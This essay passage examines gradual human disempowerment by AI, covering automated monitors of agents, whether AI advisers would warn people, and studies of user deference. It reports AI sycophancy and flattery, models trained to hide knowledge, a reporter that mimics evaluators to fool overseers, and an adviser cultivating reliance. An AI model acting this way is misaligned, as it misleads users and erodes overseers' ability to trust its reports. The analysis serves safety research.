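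AI systems also monitor AI agents. In August 2026, an automated monitor at Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. If one transcript in a thousand contained a serious problem, a person who read 50 at random would find at least one in only about 5% of weeks. AI sorting gives reviewers a much better chance of finding the kinds of problems it recognizes, but nobody sees the problems it ranks too low.

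Russell and colleagues also needed an AI detector to find out how much AI writing was in the newspapers. A survey that used AI to read every council's published minutes might be far more complete than anything a university department could do by hand. It would leave the resident better informed, as long as somebody could find out when it was wrong.

### One stage or every stage

The survey might wrongly report that 90% of councils write their own budgets, when the true figure is 40%. If five more stages lay between this error and the resident, and each had an independent 30% chance of catching it, the error would reach her with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If AI took over one of the five and always missed the error, the probability would rise only to 0.7⁴, or about 24%, because the other four stages could still catch it. If AI took over all five and every system missed the error for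 the same reason, it would always reach her.

When AI systems all miss the error for the same reason, none of them is left to correct it. If five systems each had an independent 60% chance of catching it, all five would miss it only about 1% of the time, far less often than the people in the example. Systems from different companies catch some of each other's mistakes, but they learn from much of the same text, so they probably share more blind spots than five people with different jobs would. People can share a blind spot too, as when a dozen reporters copy the same press release.

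A person in the chain also helps only if she can see something besides the AI's output. Kavukcuoglu's remark reached some Swedish readers through Techkoll's *Deepmind-chefen säger att AI:ns självförbättring ligger bakom Googles senaste språng* (2026), a short article that the site labels as written by AI and reviewed by a named person. It draws on the Financial Times interview and on a summary of it by Techmeme, a news aggregator. A reviewer who reads only the article can correct its Swedish. If he also reads the interview, he can check whether Kavukcuoglu said what the article reports, but not whether Google's models really helped to improve themselves.

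Anthropic's estimate comes closer to having AI at every stage between people and the evidence, particularly for someone who hears about it from a chatbot. But Anthropic's researchers do the work that the estimate describes. If Claude had reported that it led 80% of that work, many of them would have known from their own work that week that something was wrong. The resident has such direct knowledge only about her own town. If the survey lists her council among those that write their own budgets, she can go to a meeting and ask who wrote this year's budget.

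## Whether AI advisers would give warning

The resident could also skip the surveys, give an AI system thirty years of council minutes, and ask it whether the council still controls the budget. An AI system that people ask to assess their own situation is an AI adviser. If such advisers were competent and honest, shifting baselines and the retirement of witnesses might not matter much, because anybody could get a good second opinion in a minute.

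Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that people's AI advisers would warn them. This was his main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* in an online discussion with two of the paper's authors, Jan Kulveit and David Krueger. He assumed that developers had solved "single-single alignment," which means that one AI system reliably does what one person wants. People would then ask their AI systems where a given way of running a company or a country would lead, and they would choose a different way if the answer was total human disempowerment.

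In the strongest form of the argument, shareholders, board members and heads of government want to keep their power, so each would reject an arrangement that threatened it, even if they were not public-spirited and did not cooperate. If a few organizations went astray anyway, everyone else could notice with the help of their own advisers and stop them, for example through the courts. Greenblatt accepted that institutions might delude large numbers of people, but he did not believe that very powerful people would wait to ask for advice until their own organizations had already deluded them.

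The argument has four premises:

1. The AI can tell where the arrangement leads.
2. It says so when somebody asks.
3. People do ask, and they believe the answer.
4. They can act on it.

If each premise has an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is poor protection for one leader, but Greenblatt needs only some leaders to get the warning and use it. If twenty leaders each had an independent 41% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. However, the first two premises are about the AI, and leaders who consult the same model would share its failures, so the chance that anyone succeeds could not exceed 0.8², or 64%, however many leaders there are.

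### Can the AI tell?

Christiano points out that machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. This applies to AI advisers too, since developers can't wait twenty years to grade a forecast about a town council. A commenter trying to explain Kulveit's position suggested that companies might build AI that outperforms people at most paid work but remains poor at problems like gradual loss of control, which the market doesn't reward solving and the training data hardly covers.

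The same commenter replied that if a very capable AI system can't foresee the problem, people can't either. That is probably true, but people who know that nobody can foresee the outcome may be more careful than people who have consulted a brilliant adviser and heard no objection. Tom Davidson mostly criticizes the thesis in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but he also mentions that even superintelligent AI might not see where competition was leading.

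Researchers have proposed training models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and comparing their forecasts with what happened next. This could show whether a model has any long-range judgment, but the test is partial because history has no example of a society that stopped needing human work.

An adviser's baseline for what is normal also comes from its training data, so it can shift as people's baselines do. A model trained mostly on documents from the 2040s might tell the resident that her council works like most others, and that might be true. Models have an advantage over a newly hired clerk because their training data can still include the old minutes. But if the total amount of text grows by 20% a year, text written before the change will make up only about 6% of the total (1/1.2¹⁵) after fifteen years.

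It seems to be an open question whether successive models judge the same arrangement more and more leniently. A researcher could easily test this by giving each new model the same file on the council and comparing the answers. The resident can partly protect herself by asking what the council could do in 2020 that it can't do now, instead of asking whether anything looks unusual.

### Will it say so?

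An AI adviser may detect a problem and still give a more comfortable answer. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users when it should be accurate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in 390 conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for a favorable answer. The share of conversations in which a model gave in or flattered unduly ranged from 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred one that had already made a model fail. Most of the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a mayor might get an honest answer about her town at first and a more comfortable one after arguing.

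Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreeable answers highly, which can make models sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it was too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) doubt that training on people's preferences is usually the main cause of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published intermediate versions. Before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

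If larger models are similar, the texts and example conversations that developers choose matter more than what users reward. This is also the closest thing to evidence that a model's standards depend on its training data, although it concerns flattery rather than judgments about control.

Owners can also steer a model without retraining it by changing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a prompt that put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 64% to 7%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 27% to 3%. The models also became colder and more often ignored what users said about their own feelings.

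In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly challenge a single model's answers to factual questions. The model was accurate 82% of the time when instructed to be objective, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when instructed to agree with the user. A councillor who consults an adviser that came with the budget software would not normally know which kind of instructions it had.

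Owners have already used this power. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. Users could find it because the model would repeat its prompt, but a bias trained into the model would have been much harder to find. The chatbot made by the Chinese company DeepSeek declines to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Neither case was about human control, but a company that sells budget software has an obvious interest in how an adviser answers the resident's question.

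Davidson describes how such steering could become widespread. Companies might stop offering truthful AI on subjects where it made them look bad, customers might prefer AI that flattered them, and governments might want AI that justified what they were already doing. Eventually even the companies' staff might have no truthful model to consult, and no AI would warn of a catastrophe. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely. Models have to be truthful where people can check them, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. Employees also have strong reasons to want truthful models for themselves.

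### What a model knows and what a checker would believe

Developers could try to train honesty by rewarding only true answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using plans too complicated for people to follow. People judge the results through a camera, but a bad plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera keeps showing a picture of it. The system can predict what the camera will show, so it presumably represents the trick somewhere inside itself. The developers therefore add a component that answers questions, called the reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

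This training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" translates what the system itself represents into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and answers accordingly.

| Case | Camera shows | Truth | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: quiet day | Diamond | Diamond is there | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Training: clumsy theft | Empty stand | Diamond is gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
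| Later: hidden theft | Diamond | Diamond is gone | "Gone" | "Safe" |

Both reporters get a perfect score in training, so the developers can't use the score to tell them apart. They differ only in the last case, where the answer matters most. If people sometimes mislabel the training cases, the simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

A council's control over its budget is hidden much as the diamond is, because the minutes don't show it. People who labeled training cases by reading the minutes would probably mark a council that had lost control as still having it, and a model could learn to report what a reader of the minutes would conclude. People whose own baselines had shifted would also keep making the same kind of mistake.

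This kind of mistake is especially damaging. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if evaluators' errors follow a pattern a model can learn, any model that earns the highest possible reward in every situation simulates its evaluators. They also proved that, even with perfect evaluation in training, no training method that depends only on a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model if the evaluators would go wrong in some later situation. These results do not show that dishonest models are likely, and they do not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings.

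Some of those methods have worked in experiments. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews research in which simple probes of a model's internal activity recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's sex, while denying that they had it. Their most effective technique for uncovering this knowledge was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret. But their auditors knew there was a secret to look for, and the resident would not.

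*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests another approach, in which a model learns from evaluators of varying quality so that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work.

The most encouraging result is that today's strongest models, when nobody has trained them to hide anything, seem mostly to report the beliefs that their other answers reflect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used many responses from each model to infer what it believed about a case, and then asked it for a probability. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive value of the inferred belief. But an honest adviser may not know enough to give warning. If it has seen only the minutes, it may sincerely believe that the council is in control.

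### Will people ask, and believe the answer?

People already ask AI for advice on important matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority and apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. This supports Greenblatt's third premise, though it is easier to ask an AI what to write to one's husband than whether one's job still matters.

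However, people may not welcome a candid answer. In one of their studies, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions of their model. Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Compared with the version with no special instructions, they also found it less trustworthy and were more likely to become less confident in their opinions after talking to it. But these participants had nothing at stake. Greenblatt's argument is about people like a chief executive who might lose her company, and who therefore has a better reason to put up with an unpleasant adviser.

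Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, was less sure that good advice would get through. He suggested a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom," under which an AI system that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom out of nothing. The mayor may want her town to stay independent, but she may also want to avoid awkward questions and keep her colleagues happy. An adviser that helps her avoid the questions is still doing what she wants. Developers could build an adviser that prioritized the wishes she would endorse on reflection, but then they would be deciding which of her wishes counted, and the adviser would be steering her.

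Greenblatt's argument does not depend on everyone listening to AI advice. Another commenter estimated that if only 1% of people took it seriously, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold but would not disappear.

The opposite problem is that people may trust an adviser too much. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only give advice. The share of a person's behavior that follows the advice, ε, changes from one round of conversation to the next:

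ε(next round) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the adviser's messages build it up. If both stay constant, ε, the share of the time the person follows the advice, settles at η/(η + δ). If δ is 0.02, the person ends up following the advice a third of the time when the answers are plain and η is 0.01, and 80% of the time when they are flattering and η is 0.08.

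If the adviser's reward is the person's approval in each round, building up reliance increases its total reward only when the relationship is long. In one of Oberman's examples, the adviser does best by simply answering when a session lasts fifteen rounds, but by cultivating reliance when it lasts sixteen. The person does not experience the growing reliance as a loss. Oberman's model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, so it probably exaggerates the danger for them. Still, someone who asked an adviser every day whether she was in control might give up some control by doing so.

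### Can they act on it?

Kulveit mainly replied that Greenblatt credited individuals with more control than they have even today. Chief executives and prime ministers get power, status and money from their institutions, and in exchange they largely do what the institution needs. Kulveit thinks this bargain is mostly unconscious, so leaders sincerely believe in doing what the institution needs. On this view, a warning that reached a leader might change very little.

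In the discussion under Davidson's essay, Kulveit gave the example of the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he no longer has much say over them. Another commenter objected that English kings did notice their loss of power, since Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament and was executed. The example shows that formal power can outlast real power, but the kings who lost real power knew they were losing it.

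Kulveit also imagined an adviser that gives the warning but can't help. It tells the user that they are on a path to gradual disempowerment, and that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. It then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilize the government, because that would be illegal and other AI systems are watching it on the government's behalf, and offers mental health advice instead. The scenario is a joke, but safeguards that stop AI from helping people seize power could also stop it from helping them take power back.

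Krueger's objection was about competition. He described two teams, A and B, each made up of people and AI. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in B ask the same, on condition that they stay in charge. Krueger predicted that A would survive, but its people would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt asked why the winner had to take everything. He also thought the condition would put B at almost no disadvantage if alignment was solved, because B's AI could pursue power exactly as A's did and still let B's people decide how to use it in the end. He thought B would then have nearly a 50% chance of winning.

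Greenblatt worked out a second case in which alignment was not yet solved. Suppose one team has a random head start of up to three months, and B spends one month on safety, which gives it a 50% chance of aligning its AI. B stays ahead only if it began with a lead of more than a month, a 2/6 chance. Its chance of winning with aligned AI is therefore 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, a third of what it was before. Greenblatt thought this was bad but did not count it as gradual disempowerment, because the problem came from unaligned AI.

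He suspected that they really disagreed about whether staying in charge would set a team back once or every year. Suppose A and B start with equal resources. If staying in charge takes 10% of B's resources once, and both teams then grow equally fast, B will always have 90% as much as A. If B instead falls behind by another 5% every year, it will have 36% as much after 20 years and 8% after 50. Krueger expected something like the second case, because people could always gain an advantage by checking their AI less thoroughly, and those who did would win. He also pointed out that an organization whose leaders take hours or weeks to think about a decision can't compete with one where AI decides in seconds. Greenblatt answered that leaders could let AI run everything and still ask it, now and then, whether they were about to lose power.

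Some leaders might get the warning, believe it and accept the outcome. One of the paper's authors, also commenting under Davidson's essay, suggested that people might let their AI do as it pleased after a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Each person who took such a deal would make it harder for the others to refuse.

People without much power would need advisers that worked for them. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, proposes requiring AI developers to give other companies deep access to their models, so that those companies could compete to align them with different users. He thinks aligned AI representatives would mostly solve the problem. A critic replied that a government running tens of thousands of stronger AI systems would persuade the citizen's representative to take its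 side. *Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes AI delegates that speak for people, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks such measures do not address the central problem of competition.

### If handing over control is a good idea

Davidson questions whether people should want to stop the process at all. He argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better in each respect. On this view, keeping people in charge might be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen. He also expects that people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they arose, because it is gradual, but this assumes that people would notice the problems.

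If he is right, an adviser that gives no warning may be giving good advice. It might tell the resident that her council can no longer write a budget and that the town is better off. But an adviser that was flattering her, or one whose owner sold the budget software, would probably tell her the same thing. A reassuring answer is therefore weak evidence, like the council's fifteen approvals. A warning from an adviser whose owner would prefer silence is much stronger evidence.

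Her question also has two parts. The first, whether the council could still produce a different budget, is factual, and the town could check by trying. The second, whether it matters if the council can't, is partly a question of values. If an adviser answers only the second part, the resident has to trust its judgment on the subject she is least able to check. Davidson's argument makes the factual part more important, because he recommends the handover only if the AI is aligned, and people who could still take the work back would have a remedy if the AI turned out to be misaligned.

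### Where the parties really differ

Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree about whom AI systems will serve. Greenblatt expects the people who run organizations to keep explicit control and to have AI that represents them personally. Kulveit expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry, and doubts that anyone is seriously trying to align today's models with individual users. The evidence on system prompts supports Kulveit's view for now, because a chatbot's owner can make it candid or flattering without asking the user. But companies could change this, and a chief executive can write her own system prompt.

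The disagreement with Krueger is about whether keeping people in charge will continue to require trade-offs. That depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which political arguments can't settle.

Greenblatt and Davidson differ much less about what will happen to ordinary people. Both think that power could become concentrated in very few hands, and Greenblatt said that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring. He argued that some humans would keep control, because the powerful would be warned and would act for their own sake. An AI adviser might truthfully tell a chief executive that a new arrangement will leave her in charge and everybody else without influence. She would have no selfish reason to reject the arrangement or to tell the resident about it.

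## Evidence on whether people are noticing

Even if a chief executive keeps a warning to herself, people may still notice on their own that something is wrong. People have used AI chatbots in large numbers for about four years, long enough to check whether they have become uneasy or just got used to them. American polls suggest that many people are uneasy, but experiments and records of real conversations suggest that people often miss how AI is affecting their own judgment.

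### The objection that people fight back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes things worse but leave out negative feedback, in which a harm provokes a reaction that slows it down. He finds it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without reflecting on its condition or resisting much.

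His historical examples are the Luddites, who were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. The harm was also easy to notice in these cases, because a weaver whose wages have collapsed knows it without relying on anyone else's report.

Jedlička's point about expectations is more relevant to slow change. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He calls this a "social singularity." People who compare the present with a future they fear can object before they have lost anything, unlike the people in the moving-baseline model.

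Some people have already noticed. Jedlička mentions hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by poisoning its training data, and the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, whose union won limits on how studios could use AI. The writers acted before AI had replaced many of them, and they won partly because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the implicit support that comes from being needed, so the strike shows that people can win limits on AI if they notice early, but not that they could if they noticed late.

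Jedlička acknowledges that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. He also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to defend it, so people could mobilize for AI as well as against it. His objection is stronger against the claim that nobody would notice than against the claim that people would fail to stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance but expect it to fail.

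### Six years of polls

If people get used to AI the way they get used to cold weeks, their concern should fall, or at least stop rising, as AI becomes part of daily life. The best series for testing this is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned, alongside the percentage of adults who use ChatGPT, which comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

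| Year | All adults | Under 30 | Aged 50–64 | Use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 41 | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 43 | – |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 59 | 18 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 56 | 23 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 52 | 34 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 47 | 44 |

Pew Research Center worded the concern question slightly differently in 2021 and changed the ChatGPT question in 2026, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Neither change is likely to explain the main pattern. Concern among all adults rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT came out. It has hardly moved since, while the share of adults using ChatGPT has more than doubled over those three years.

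The flat line could mean that people formed an opinion in 2023 and kept it, or that they have not got used to AI. It could also mean that they keep getting used to AI while it keeps spreading, since the moving-baseline model produces a constant gap when the decline is steady. The series does show that three years of growing familiarity did not make the concern go away.

The results by age group are more informative. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, as expected from habituation, but among people under 30 it rose by 13. These changes are too large to be sampling noise. The margin of error was 1.8 points for the whole 2026 sample, so it would be about 3.6 points for a quarter of the sample and about 5 points for a change between two groups of that size.

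Young adults are also heavy users. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and over. Concern has therefore risen most in a group with a lot of exposure to AI, the opposite of what habituation predicts. However, these are group averages, and the young people who worry may not be the ones who use chatbots. The groups' membership also changes, since about a quarter of the people who were under 30 in 2023 had turned 30 by 2026.

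Two other polls show a recent rise in concern. Gallup's survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Someone looking at this series in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that people were getting used to AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger rise in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Most of that rise seems to have come from people who had been undecided, since the share with no answer fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by 4. Quinnipiac's percentages are higher partly because Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52% did.

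All three series are American, and the longest covers less than five years. They count against the idea that people will quietly get used to AI within a few years, but they can't rule out that this will happen over decades.

### What people are worried about

Much of the worry is about jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. Among those under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%. Gottfried and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of adults think AI is advancing too quickly.

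A 2025 Pew Research Center survey came closer to measuring disempowerment by asking Americans how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives. Only 13% said a great deal or quite a bit, while 57% said not much or none. About 61% wanted more control over how AI was used, up 6 points in a year. These people have noticed something they can't control, but it might be a chatbot they can't remove from their phone. Pew didn't ask whether they have less say over their town or their employer than they used to.

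When people say what they want instead, they often ask for a human to check the AI's work. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that people accept AI for many medical and administrative tasks but mostly don't want it to work without human oversight. For uses like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with AI and 30% were comfortable. A hospital could satisfy this demand by having a doctor approve every AI diagnosis, but this would protect patients very little if the doctor approved them as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

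### Disempowering conversations with Claude

Polls can't show whether people notice what happens to them when they use AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a resident of the town is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into caring less about it. Or she might be short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, and submit one that doesn't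 reflect her position.

The researchers could rarely tell somebody's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one graded this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases included an assistant confirming a user's delusions and users handing over many of their decisions.

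Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and around 5% of those about health or about society and culture. It appeared in under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of the total. The overall average therefore understates the risk for someone who asks Claude about their marriage.

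The researchers compared Claude's grades with human ratings and report that over 95% were within one level of a person's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a grader that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every rating except "severe." The figures are good enough to show that disempowering conversations happen and where they are concentrated, but small differences between figures may mean little.

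Some users' messages showed that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting imagined conspirators. Most expressed no regret and kept believing it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude had written or coached and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me." Both figures are probably too low, since people who discover a mistake a month later rarely return to the same conversation to report it.

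Users' ratings also suggest that people notice when they have sent a message that doesn't sound like them, but not when they have come to believe something untrue. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a much lower share, but this is partly circular because the graders often identified them by the user's regret.

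This matters for Jedlička's objection because negative feedback requires people to signal that something is wrong. Ratings are one of the main signals AI companies get from users, and here users approved of the conversations that might harm them. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which replies people would prefer. Using it to choose among up to 32 replies neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of disempowering ones.

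In the rated sample, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within the riskiest topics. But the trend is suggestive at best, because the people who leave ratings may have changed. As Claude made fewer simple mistakes, for instance, fewer people would have had reason to complain about them, and emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample even if they were no more common overall.

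### Opinions that come from the writing assistant

An AI writing assistant can also change people's opinions without their noticing. In an experiment that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to suggest favorable arguments, and others had one set up to suggest unfavorable arguments. The assistants affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. In later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with more than 2,500 people, most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. Warning them about the bias did not prevent the effect.

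*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) explains how such an opinion could last. It describes a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and she keeps shopping there. Eventually she comes to see herself as the sort of person who shops at Waitrose, although without the suggestion she might have picked Aldi, which is cheaper. She could sincerely tell a pollster that this was her own choice. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. A friend's advice could have had the same effect on her, but a friend would not be giving the same advice to millions of other people.

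### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when AI is wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people on "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

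In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to each problem, with a short explanation either way. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
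| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates how much thinking they gave up, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer without it. The drop in accuracy gives a better estimate. Wrong chatbot answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all problems, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference on the rest, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of consultations (14.3/0.528).

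The results on confidence are more relevant to noticing. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. The average accuracy of people with the chatbot was about 51%, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people without it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. In the other two experiments, neither time pressure nor a combination of payment and feedback on each answer eliminated the tendency to follow the chatbot when it was wrong.

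The participants' trust in the chatbot may have been reasonable, since few chatbots get half of these problems wrong, and Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed the wrong answers less often, and those who trusted AI more followed them more often. A related study, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that people become less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate.

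### People who feel more capable

In a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day, the experience participants reported most often was a stronger sense of being able to shape their own lives (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*). Between April and June 2025, the researchers had participants keep diaries, interviewed them, and observed them at home and at work.

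These feelings persisted even after serious failures. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had helped her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a cult. Participants with unstable lives tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and to report the largest gains.

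Some participants had reservations. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." Elsa, a German actor and writer, felt powerless over what AI would do to society. "I can't stop it," she said. Most were skeptical about AI's effects on society but did not plan to change how they used it.

Several of the researchers work at Google, which makes a popular chatbot. The study recruited only daily users, so it may have missed people who stopped using AI because they felt it weakening them. It also recorded participants' feelings rather than their abilities, and the researchers acknowledge that feeling more capable may not translate into lasting capability. METR's trials with software developers found that people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. Still, some of the gains were probably real. One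 parent of an autistic child can now question a specialist's advice, which gives that parent more control than before, whatever AI does to society.

### How both can be true

The polls and the studies of individuals measure different things. In the February 2026 survey that Gottfried and colleagues report, 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. About 30% of adults said that chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said that chatbots hurt it. On how well informed they were, 28% said that chatbots helped and 5% that chatbots hurt. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so most users reported each of these benefits.

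A person can reasonably worry about AI and still use it every day. A commuter can believe that cars are ruining her city and still drive to work, because her own car makes almost no difference to the traffic and gets her there sooner. Rising use therefore doesn't show that people have stopped noticing, and people who grow more worried may not use AI less.

But people also have better information about society than about themselves. Newspapers report layoffs, but not that a particular resident now accepts the first answer she is given. Shaw and Nave could measure the effect of a wrong chatbot because they had a second group working without one, but the resident can't compare herself with a version of herself who never used AI. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) suggests that researchers could eventually have a similar problem, because AI may already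 have influenced the people whose behavior they would want to use as a baseline.

Overall, the evidence fits Christiano's forecast of vague public unease fairly well. People who worry about AI in general but are pleased with their own chatbots are likely to support rules for other people's AI, and have little reason to check whether their own judgment has changed.

It is unclear how common such changes are. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that most studies of people relying on AI for important decisions measure willingness or self-reported use rather than what people actually did. The conversations with Claude are a partial exception because they record behavior, but they usually end before showing what the user did next.

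### From individuals to institutions

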